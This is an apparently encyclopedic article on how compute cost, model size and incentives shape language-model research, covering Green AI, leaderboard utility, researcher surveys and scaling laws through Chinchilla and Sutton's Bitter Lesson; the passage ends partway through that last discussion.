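# Performance before efficiency: compute cost, model size and incentives in language-model research

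## What a language-model result costs, and the complaint about it

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. People use these models to answer questions, translate, summarise documents and write code. Researchers compare them mainly by their scores on shared tests, and since about 2019 some have complained that this ignores the hardware, money and electricity used to achieve each score. They argue that because the field rewards the highest score, in practice it favours whoever can buy the most hardware and gives few people much reason to look for cheaper methods.

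A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It makes predictions using parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and a model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which the model predicts the text in a very large corpus while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a much smaller and more specific collection, such as examples of good answers. Inference means running the finished model to produce output.

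Most of this work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Google also builds its own equivalent, the TPU. Engineers measure the amount of calculation, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, or in GPU-hours, each one GPU running for one hour. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. A leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores, and the state of the art is the best published score at a given time.

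### Red AI and Green AI

Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah Smith and Oren Etzioni, of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, gave the complaint its standard form in *Green AI* (2019). They began from an earlier estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the compute used in the most demanding training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling about every four months. They blamed the field's focus on state-of-the-art results, and pointed to leaderboards that listed accuracy but not the compute used.

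In 2019, Red AI was defined as research that seeks state-of-the-art accuracy "through the use of massive computational power", in effect buying the result. Green AI was research that "yields novel results without increasing computational cost, and ideally reducing it". The 2020 revision changed both definitions. Red AI became research that uses massive compute while disregarding the computational cost, and Green AI became research that takes that cost into account and encourages reducing it. The change affects borderline cases, such as a team that doubles its compute, reports every GPU-hour and shows that the gain justified the increase. That team's work doesn't meet the 2019 definition of Green AI, but has a fair claim to meet the 2020 one.

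Neither version condemns large experiments. Schwartz and colleagues call Red AI valuable and say only that it had become too dominant. They supported this by counting what a small sample of conference papers set out to improve. They wanted efficiency to count as a contribution in its own right and authors to publish a "price tag" for developing, training and running each model.

Part of their case rests on diminishing returns. They argue that performance grows at best with the logarithm of model size, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute again. If one extra point of accuracy takes ten times the compute, two points take a hundred times. In their example from image recognition, moving from one model (ResNet) to a successor (ResNeXt) took almost 35% more calculation per image and raised accuracy by 0.5%. They concede that using much more compute still improved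 results, though at a falling rate, and that nobody knew where the gains would stop.

### The three factors of cost

A published result typically consists of a model, the data behind it and a score. Schwartz and colleagues estimate the cost of producing such a result, R, as

$$Cost(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of training examples and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training starts, such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to": doubling any one factor doubles the cost, and doubling all three multiplies it by eight.

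For a language model, the natural "example" is a token, and E, the computation needed to process one, rises with the number of parameters used. Google's BERT-large, a leading model of 2018, had roughly 350 million parameters, and by 2019 OpenAI's largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. An extreme case outside language is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, whose best version needed 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs to play a single game.

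D, the size of the training dataset, grew even faster. BERT-large was trained on 3 billion word-pieces. A year later, Facebook trained RoBERTa on roughly 40 billion, which took about 25,000 GPU-hours.

H can dwarf both. Google researchers trained over 12,800 networks in one automated search for a better design. DeepMind researchers tried 1,500 hyperparameter settings on an older type of language model and showed that, with enough tuning, it could match the state of the art. The finding was useful but awkward, because a fair comparison would have required the same effort on every rival model, and hardly anyone could pay for that.

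A research paper normally shows E and D, or enough to work them out: the size and design of the model, and the amount of text. H is the factor that goes missing. Authors tend to report the single best result and say little about the runs that led up to it, and Schwartz and colleagues note that the few full accounts had surprised other researchers. A reader who sees only E and D knows what it would cost to repeat the last step, and has no idea what it cost to find out which step to take. (Several companies also keep the size and training data of their flagship models secret, in which case outsiders lack all three factors.)

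The relation is a simplification, as its inventors say. It leaves out the number of epochs, or full passes through the data, though training for ten epochs costs about ten times as much as training for one. Hyperparameter settings also change E, so the H experiments don't all cost the same.

### One training run, priced

A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens is small by the standards of 2026, though it has 20 times the parameters of BERT-large and was trained on more than 600 times as much text.

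For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much calculation again. That gives 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

In the terms above, E is 42 billion FLOP per token, D is 2 trillion tokens and H is 1.

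Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022 that many firms still rent out, has a peak speed of just under 1,000 teraflops (trillions of FLOP per second) in the arithmetic common in training. Real runs are much slower because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory and from other chips, so this estimate assumes a sustained 400 teraflops. At that speed the run takes 210 million GPU-seconds, or about 58,000 GPU-hours. That is ten months on one server with eight GPUs, or under three days on a thousand GPUs if each ran at the same speed.

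The price of a GPU-hour varies a great deal with how and where one rents. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the implied rental price of an H100 at $2.95 on 28 November 2026. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 in an index of completed rentals from smaller specialist providers and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised rates. The index gives more weight to large deals, which may explain some of the gap, and the two series don't cover the same days.

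The big cloud companies charge far more for GPUs on demand. Laurent's *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (2026) lists an eight-GPU H100 server at $55.04 an hour from Amazon and $88.49 from Google. Buyers who commit for a year pay much less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026.

| Rate | Dollars per GPU-hour | One run | Three runs' worth of compute | Ten runs' worth |
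|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | 2.35 | $137,000 | $411,000 | $1.4 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | 2.74 | $160,000 | $480,000 | $1.6 million |
| Implied price, 28 November 2026 (EconoTimes) | 2.95 | $172,000 | $516,000 | $1.7 million |
| Median advertised rate, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | 3.53 | $206,000 | $618,000 | $2.1 million |
| Amazon, on demand (Laurent) | 6.88 | $401,000 | $1.2 million | $4.0 million |
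| Google, on demand (Laurent) | 11.06 | $645,000 | $1.9 million | $6.5 million |

The same calculation costs nearly five times as much at Google's on-demand rate as on a one-year contract, which is one reason to distrust any dollar figure given without its rate. Rates also change over time. One-year contracts were $1.70 in October 2025, when the run would have cost $99,000. Newer chips don't necessarily lower the cost either. Nvidia's later B200 rented for $9.52 in late November, a little over three times the price of the H100, so it saves money only if it sustains a little over three times the speed, about 1,300 teraflops here.

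The last two columns of the table include H. Developers don't repeat a ten-month run ten times to choose a setting. They tune on small models and short runs, and stop unpromising runs early. Suppose a team runs 100 trials that each use 2% of the compute of the final run. Together with the final run, they use as much compute as three full runs, which raises the bill at $2.95 from $172,000 to about $516,000 and the time on the eight-GPU server from ten months to two and a half years. With several false starts at full size, a factor of ten is plausible. A factor of 1,500, the number of settings in the DeepMind study, would cost about $258 million at full size. These values of H are assumptions because papers don't report it.

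Electricity is a small part of the bill. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 58,000 GPU-hours use at most 41 megawatt-hours for the chips alone. An eight-GPU server from Nvidia draws up to 10.2 kilowatts in all, which raises the maximum to about 74 megawatt-hours before cooling. These totals are roughly what four to seven American homes use in a year, though how close actual consumption comes to such maximums is disputed. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs between $4,000 and $7,500, or 2 to 4% of the $172,000, and the rental price already includes it. A team that watches only its budget therefore has very little reason to track its energy use.

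These estimates cover producing a research result, but not using the model afterward. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of the figure for training. The model in the example will therefore use as much compute for inference as for its final training run after processing 6 trillion tokens, three times its training corpus. A popular product can pass that point quickly, while a model built mainly for a paper may never come near it.

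### What "efficiency" is supposed to fix

The word covers at least three worries, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched or make them worse.

One concern is environmental. Generating electricity releases carbon, and Schwartz and colleagues wanted to reduce those emissions. The field's emissions depend on how much energy it uses in total and how utilities generate it, and cheaper computation doesn't necessarily lower total energy use. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, describes token prices that plunged during 2026 while usage surged. This is a case of the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that people may use more of a resource as it becomes cheaper. Moving a training run to a region with clean power cuts its emissions but does nothing for anyone who couldn't afford the run.

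Schwartz and colleagues were also concerned with access, and hoped that "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" could write papers good enough for the leading conferences. A laptop that sustained one teraflop would need more than 2,600 years for the run above. The undergraduate could instead fine-tune an existing 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, which takes about three GPU-hours by the same arithmetic, or some nine dollars. Schwartz and colleagues praised the public release of pretrained models for this reason. Whether that counts as equal access depends on the research question, since it is enough for adapting a model but of little use for studying how pretraining itself works. Free GPUs for students would help with pretraining research, but would also raise energy use.

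The complaint also concerns scientific clarity, which would matter even if electricity were clean and hardware free. Suppose one team tries 200 settings for its new model and five for the older model it compares against, and the new one wins. The win may reflect a better design or only more tuning, and readers can't tell which unless they know how many settings were tried for each model. Schwartz and colleagues say that in their earlier work the choice of the better model depended heavily on the compute available during development. They propose that researchers report a curve of the best performance to expect at each budget instead of one final score. Such a curve wouldn't save energy or give anyone more hardware, but it would show readers how performance changes with the budget.

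The complaint also holds that compute grew because the field prizes state-of-the-art scores. The growth alone can't establish that. Larger models may have won because they were better, in which case a field that counted every GPU-hour would probably have built them anyway. So it matters whether authors and reviewers favour scores over efficiency, and whether there were unexplored ways to reach the same scores with less compute. It also matters who holds the hardware, and whether well-equipped groups publish more because of their GPUs or because they also attract the strongest researchers. Since 2019, conferences have written rules on reporting compute, and the price of using a model has fallen steeply. Another question is whether either change has affected what people disclose or choose to build.

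## What papers, leaderboards and reviewers reward

One can partly test the complaint that the field prizes scores over efficiency by checking what authors claim in their papers. Schwartz and colleagues examined 60 papers from three leading conferences: the 2018 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), NeurIPS 2018 (machine learning) and CVPR 2019 (computer vision). For each paper, they recorded whether the main claimed contribution was better accuracy or a related measure, better efficiency, both, or something else.

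| Conference | Aimed at accuracy | Aimed at efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 | 90% | 10% |
| NeurIPS 2018 | 80% | 55% |
| CVPR 2019 | 75% | 20% |

The NeurIPS shares add up to 135%, so at least 35% of the papers there must have claimed both. The 55% is also the least reliable number in the table. Many NeurIPS papers proved how quickly an algorithm improves with more steps or examples, and Schwartz and colleagues counted these proofs as efficiency results, even though they need not reduce the compute that any working system uses.

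The sample is small, and Schwartz and colleagues don't say how they chose the papers or how many came from each conference. If they took 20 from each, which fits the round percentages, the 10% at ACL is two papers. If those 20 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Still, 18 papers against two is too wide a gap to attribute to chance, though a biased selection of papers could explain it.

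A bigger problem is that the count covers papers' aims but doesn't measure their compute. A paper that reports higher accuracy may have got it from cleaner data on a single GPU, which isn't Red AI under either definition. So the count is decent evidence that authors in 2018 promoted their work on its accuracy, but no evidence that they achieved it by using more compute.

### Efficiency as a way to go bigger

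A larger study, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), seems at first to contradict the Green AI count. They read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another machine-learning conference, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. In each of more than 3,500 sentences, they marked every property that the paper presented as desirable. They began with a short list of values from earlier work on ethics and added new ones as they found them.

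Performance came first, appearing in 96% of the papers. Generalization (doing well on new data or tasks) followed at 89%, then building on past work at 88%, quantitative evidence at 85%, efficiency at 84% and novelty at 77%. Efficiency was twelve points behind performance, so it does not seem to have been neglected.

Much of the difference between these results and those of Schwartz and colleagues arises because the two groups asked different questions. Schwartz and colleagues asked what a paper's main contribution was, while Birhane and colleagues asked whether a paper praised a property anywhere in the sections they read. A paper whose main contribution is a new top score will often add that the method is also fast. Schwartz and colleagues would count it as an accuracy paper, while Birhane and colleagues would count it as valuing efficiency.

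Birhane and colleagues also examined what authors meant by efficiency, a category that includes speed, low cost, shorter training, and modest use of memory, energy, data or human labels. They found that authors usually praised efficiency because it let them scale up to a larger model or dataset on the same hardware. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency, or about 13 of the 100 studied, valued needing few resources. Many papers offered evidence that their method made larger scale possible, but none offered evidence that it could help poorly equipped groups or reduce hardware use or carbon emissions.

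Two quoted sentences show how claims about efficiency vary. One describes IMPALA, a DeepMind training system, as using resources more efficiently on one machine and also scaling to thousands. The other reports that Google's image-recognition model EfficientNet-B7 beat the previous best accuracy with 8.4 times fewer parameters. The second sentence is close to what Schwartz and colleagues were asking for, though it still puts accuracy first.

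Labelling the values in a paper involves judgement. Pairs of readers agreed on 87% of the sentence labels, but only moderately on which values a whole paper contained (0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed much better on the ranking of values across all 100 papers, which is the result that matters here. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation. Birhane and colleagues deliberately picked the most cited work because it shapes the field, so their percentages don't describe an ordinary paper, and the sample covers machine learning in general, not language papers in particular.

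*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) used word lists for ten values to analyze 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022. Abstracts in AI-related fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, whereas efficiency stood out, alongside performance, in computer architecture and operating systems. Word lists are a crude measure (Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling and found that it missed the subtler cases), and abstracts include only what researchers thought worth the space. That selectivity is almost an advantage here, because it shows what researchers choose to emphasize. If efficiency appears in the full text of most influential papers but doesn't distinguish the field's abstracts, it is probably a supporting claim for most researchers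 rather than their main one.

All three studies cover published papers, so they can't show what reviewers rejected. Birhane and colleagues argue, reasonably, that authors write to win over reviewers. The text would then be a guide to what authors think reviewers want, which may differ from what reviewers reward. The small number of efficiency papers at ACL in 2018 could mean that reviewers rejected them or that hardly anyone wrote them.

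### What a ranking by accuracy leaves out

Leaderboards are easier to analyse than reviewers because their rule is public. Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky of Stanford worked out what the rule implies, borrowing the economist's notion of utility, the benefit that a consumer gets from a good. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, treat the people who use language models as consumers, and treat the leaderboard as one more consumer, whose preferences are simply its ranking. They admit that this is an odd way to describe a web page. It lets them put two functions side by side and ask where they differ. In symbols, for a model m:

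$$U_{\text{board}}(m) = f(\text{rank}(m)) \qquad U_{\text{user}}(m) = g(\text{accuracy}(m),\ \text{speed}(m),\ \text{compactness}(m),\ \ldots)$$

The rank depends only on accuracy. Nobody knows the exact shape of f or g, and g differs between users, but the argument requires only that a better rank never lowers f and that improving any one input, with the others held fixed, never lowers g.

When a leaderboard ranks models only by accuracy, a model's cost has no effect on its rank. Making the model ten times smaller or faster at the same accuracy leaves its rank unchanged, although nearly every user would be better off.

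It also follows that the ranking changes only when one model overtakes another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of a task on which a simple word-counting model scores 78%, an older neural network 81% and a model built on BERT 92%. A new model would rank second whether it scored 85% or 91%. Users would notice the difference, and some would choose the 85% model if it were light enough to run on their hardware, but the ranking gives nobody a reason to build it.

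A third gap is robustness and fairness. A model that handles unusual inputs better, or works equally well for all groups of people, ranks no higher for it unless the test covers those things.

In an invented example, a firm wants to sort customer messages by subject. A large model sorts 92% of them correctly and costs $2.00 per thousand messages, while a small one sorts 90% correctly and costs $0.10. A wrongly sorted message is worth nothing to the firm here, and the firm's benefit is the value of the correct answers minus the cost of the model.

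| Per 1,000 messages | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 920 | 900 |
| Cost | $2.00 | $0.10 |
| Place on the leaderboard | 1 | 2 |
| Net benefit if a correct answer is worth 1 cent | $7.20 | $8.90 |
| Net benefit if a correct answer is worth 20 cents | $182.00 | $179.90 |

The large model gives 20 more correct answers for $1.90 more, so it pays off if each extra correct answer is worth more than 9.5 cents to the firm. Below that, the firm should take the model in second place. The leaderboard correctly ranks the models by accuracy, but the firm needs to know which one is the better value.

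If an engineer halves the cost of the large model, the firm gains a dollar per thousand messages at 1 cent per answer, but the ranking stays the same. If a third team then submits a model that scores 92.1% and costs $12 per thousand messages, it takes first place, although a firm that used it at 1 cent per answer would lose $2.79 per thousand messages. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky were thinking of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. For some time it held the best scores on several tasks, while being too large for other researchers to reproduce and available only through a restricted service.

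The argument is valid given its assumptions, but the paper offers less evidence that rankings actually influenced what people built. Its main evidence is the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models submitted there had very many parameters and scored above 85%. That pattern would appear if the ranking discouraged small models, but also if large models were simply the best approach anyone had. The leaderboard listed each model's parameter count but didn't use it in the ranking.

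Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also name models that are counterexamples to a strong version of their claim. DistilBERT is a copy of BERT that is 40% smaller and 60% faster and keeps 97% of its language ability. ELECTRA trains up to several hundred times faster than comparable BERT-style models and scores about as well on GLUE, a popular set of language tests. People built these models because they needed them. The argument is therefore that leaderboards add no incentive to build cheap models beyond whatever incentive compute bills already provide.

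They want leaderboards to require each submission to state its size, training time, speed and energy use. Users could then weight these measures themselves and re-sort the list, since no single ranking can suit everyone. They expected voluntary reporting to have little success. Three years later, *On the Opportunities of Green Computing* (2023) supported that expectation with data from Papers With Code, a site that collected published results. Of the 20 benchmarks it tallied, ten had no efficiency measure reported for any model, and over 80% of the papers reported accuracy-type measures instead of efficiency. Some current leaderboards do show a price beside each score.

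### Why people rank by score anyway

There is a good case for rewarding accuracy. An accuracy score comes from a fixed set of questions and a fixed marking rule, so labs can compare results years apart, and anyone with the model and the test can check them. Efficiency is much harder to measure. Schwartz and colleagues point out that carbon emissions depend on the local power supply, that electricity use and running time depend on the chip, and that running time also depends on what else the machine is doing. They recommend counting floating-point operations, which doesn't depend on the hardware, but concede that the count ignores memory and changes with how well the code is written.

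An efficiency claim also means little without a level of performance. A program that labels every film review "positive" needs almost no computation and would win any contest judged on that alone. DistilBERT's smaller size is interesting only because the model keeps 97% of BERT's performance. The 96% for performance in Birhane and colleagues' count is therefore very weak evidence that the field puts performance first. A field that cared equally about both would also report performance in nearly every paper, because it couldn't state its efficiency results otherwise.

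Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call the leaderboard approach "remarkably successful" at producing more accurate models, and shared tests of this kind had driven progress in the field since the 1990s.

These are good reasons to keep the score, but they don't count against reporting compute next to it. Accuracy scores are also imperfectly comparable. Besides uneven tuning, a team that submits to a leaderboard repeatedly can fit its settings to the hidden test questions. Readers who accept that can probably accept a GPU-hour count that names the GPU. The objection is stronger against a separate efficiency ranking with no minimum quality, which is not what Schwartz and colleagues or Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed.

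### What researchers said they wanted

Authors may chase scores because the field rewards them, and *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) whether they approve. The survey, run in May and June 2022, asked them whether they agreed with a series of blunt statements and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree.

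| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on optimizing benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |

The 30-point gap on the last statement was the largest in the survey. Sixty percent agreed that the carbon footprint of training large models should be a major concern for the field. Respondents who thought the field focused too much on scale also tended to think private firms had too much influence. The correlation was 0.43, the highest between any two questions from different parts of the survey, so some of the unease about scale may be unease about private firms doing the scaling.

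These results come from 327 people who had each co-written at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. The sample over-represented the United States (58% of respondents, against 35% of ACL members) and under-represented Asia and the Pacific (8% against 26%). Nearly three quarters of respondents worked in universities, and 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter. Industry researchers were much less worried about the influence of private firms (58% against 82% of academics), and given that correlation they were probably less worried about scale too. But 88% of respondents agreed on benchmarks, and only a very skewed sample could produce that figure if most of the people who qualified disagreed.

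The guesses about colleagues' opinions are perhaps the more useful half of the survey, because people underestimated how many colleagues shared their doubts. Michael and colleagues suggest that a junior researcher may therefore avoid an important topic for fear that it won't get past review. A habit can survive this way even when most people dislike it. But the survey asked only for opinions, so it doesn't show whether the same people marked down papers without a top score when they had a stack to review in an hour. A reviewer can oppose benchmark-chasing in general and still ask an author for a missing comparison, which can be expensive to run.

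Research on large language models grew quickly between 2022 and 2024. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to identify papers on the subject at 77 leading computer-science conferences. They found 2,027 in 2022 and 7,109 in 2024, when such work made up over 60% of papers at the main language conferences.

### Counts from recent years

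Nobody seems to have repeated the Green AI count of main contributions on recent papers, so we can only judge whether the balance between performance and efficiency has shifted by combining counts that measure other things.

The literature labelled green is still small. *A Systematic Review of Green AI* (2023) identified 98 peer-reviewed publications, with marked growth since 2020. But most work on efficiency isn't labelled green. Schwartz and colleagues noted in 2019 that engineers usually wanted fast models so that a car could process images in time or a phone could hold the program.

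Xia and colleagues grouped their papers into 50 topics and compared the leading topics at each conference. The language conferences concentrated on adapting, evaluating and developing models. By 2024, efficiency was one of the main subjects at the machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), with work on compressing models, storing their parameters with fewer digits, skipping parameters that matter little, and fine-tuning only a small part of a model. Xia and colleagues read this emphasis as an interest in "scaling and optimizing" models. That description has the same ambiguity that Birhane and colleagues had found in the older papers, since more efficient training can be used to spend less or to train a bigger model.

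Efficiency is a visible but modest topic at the language conferences. At ACL 2025, efficient and low-resource methods accounted for 7.0% of main-conference papers, against 13.1% for applications and 12.4% for datasets and evaluation. Comparing this with the 10% figure for 2018 doesn't establish a decline, because the older figure probably rests on two papers and counts papers by main claim rather than subject area. A paper filed under applications may well argue that its method is efficient.

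The most detailed recent map of research topics has the same limit. *Drift Inspector* (Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,960 abstracts from the 2020 to 2025 editions of EMNLP, another large conference on language processing. A language model broke each abstract into separate statements of what the paper contributed, software grouped similar statements, and the researchers measured what share of each year's papers fell into each group. Classic tasks such as parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of sentences, lost ground. Parsing fell from 5.1% of papers in 2020 to 0.1% in 2025, while reasoning and models that handle images as well as text grew. In a companion comparison of two other conferences, ACL leaned more than COLING towards "efficient reasoning" and other topics specific to large models. However, Karimov and colleagues told their language model to leave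 out bare claims about scores. That was sensible for a map of topics, but it means the results can't show how many papers still rely on a higher score to make their case.

Counts from ACL venues are also becoming less representative of NLP researchers' work. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), these venues consistently published about 80% of active NLP researchers' papers from 2015 to 2020, but only 63% in 2025. Over the same period, the share at general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4% to 31%. Xia and colleagues found the most work on efficiency at those conferences, so a count at ACL or EMNLP alone probably understates how much of it language researchers now do.

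It is harder to see how reviewers treat efficiency papers. ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review system of the ACL conferences, formally invites papers on negative results, including ideas that seemed promising but didn't work. A direct test would compare acceptance rates for different kinds of submission. ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026) gives the figures for that year's special theme, explaining how models reach their outputs. The main conference accepted 29 of the 124 submissions on the theme (23%), compared with 18.9% of all 12,148 submissions. Submission and acceptance counts for papers on efficient methods would be better evidence of how reviewers treat them than any count of published papers.

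Conferences also signal what they value through prizes. At ACL 2026, reviewers and chairs nominated 158 papers for awards. The committee could choose best papers and outstanding papers, and give special awards for social impact and for the best resource, such as a dataset. A paper on efficiency can win a general prize, but no award is specifically for efficiency.

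## Why larger models kept winning

Few of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 thought that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem. But to justify training a larger model, researchers only needed to expect that it would beat the last one, and from 2020 on they had a formula for estimating by how much.

### What a doubling of compute buys

The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They trained many models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, all of them transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. They scored each one by its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all the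 tokens in a test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

When Kaplan and colleagues chose the best model size for each budget, the loss followed a power law:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here C is the training compute and $C_c$ is a constant, about 310 million petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 60 hours on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier. Doubling C multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.05}$, a fall of 3.4%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

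| Training compute (petaflop-days) | Cost at $2.95 per GPU-hour | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $177 | 2.66 | 7.0% |
| 10 | $1,770 | 2.37 | 9.4% |
| 100 | $17,700 | 2.11 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | $177,000 | 1.88 | 15.2% |
| 10,000 | $1.8 million | 1.68 | 18.7% |

The last column is the geometric mean, which follows from the loss. The largest runs in the study used roughly 14 petaflop-days, so the lower rows are extrapolation. The constant holds only for that test text and vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in the curve but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

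Falls of 3.4% look like a poor return. But many tokens are easy to guess at any model size, and others are close to unguessable, so a small change in the average can hide a large one on the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right. Two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, give a rough exchange rate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, report that Chinchilla's loss on Wikipedia articles was about 4% lower than Gopher's, which by the formula is worth 2.2 times the compute. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, the score rose from 60.0% to 67.6%. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, it rose from 54.4% to 65.1%. (Chinchilla saw more text in training, possibly including some of the Wikipedia test articles, so the true difference in loss may be smaller still.)

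The gains from larger models were also predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once. With a scaling law, it can train a series of small models, fit a line to their losses and forecast the large model's loss before paying to train it. Developers had no such forecast for a new type of network. Kaplan and colleagues also found that as models improved on their test text, they improved roughly in step on other kinds of text, so one large run improved many tasks at once. Even without leaderboards, a lab with $1.8 million to spend had good reason to prefer the large run to ten speculative ideas.

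### Chinchilla: the same compute, spent better

Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher with about as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Their own exponents seem to contradict this, since loss falls slightly faster with more data than with more parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they favored size because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Developers followed the advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

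Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three ways of finding the best split was to fit this formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

$$L(N, D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by a finite model, and the third is the loss added by finite data. Putting all extra compute into N shrinks the second term but leaves the third unchanged. Since compute is about 6ND, each compute budget has a best balance between N and D. All three methods estimated that the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so with ten times the compute, a model should have about 3.2 times the parameters and train on about 3.2 times the text.

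| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Compute per token of output | 560 billion FLOP | 140 billion FLOP |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |

The earlier advice was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues used the same training schedule for every model, which made short runs look worse than necessary. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, too few to show how large models behave.

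This was an efficiency result, because the model was better, took about the same compute to train, and used about a quarter as much compute for each token of output. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the new balance between model size and training data cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models. But DeepMind found it by running hundreds of training runs and then a very large one, which few other groups could have paid for. For two years the best-equipped labs had built models several times too big for their compute budgets. Copying the accepted recipe explains that mistake better than chasing scores does, because anyone chasing scores would have wanted Chinchilla's recipe.

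This evidence is limited because Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at full scale and had also changed the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the confidence intervals of the fitted formula. The 20-to-1 ratio also minimises only the cost of training, so a developer who expects heavy use should train a smaller model for longer. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) puts current leading models at up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio, to save compute at inference. Even the 7-billion-parameter run priced earlier has 286 tokens per parameter. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to scale after 2022, and a "larger" model is best understood as one that took more compute to train.

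### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, had already given the general case for relying on compute. Rich Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. His short essay contains an argument with roughly these steps:

1. The cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially, so massively more of it becomes available within slightly more time than a typical research project takes.
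2. Researchers nonetheless plan as if the amount were fixed. Within one project that is nearly true, and the quickest way to improve a system is then to build in human knowledge of the problem.
3. Systems full of such knowledge gain little from extra computation, and building them takes time away from general methods (search and learning) that gain a great deal.
4. So general methods win in the end, by a large margin.

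As evidence, he cites cases including chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, in which simpler methods that used more computation later overtook programs built on expert knowledge.

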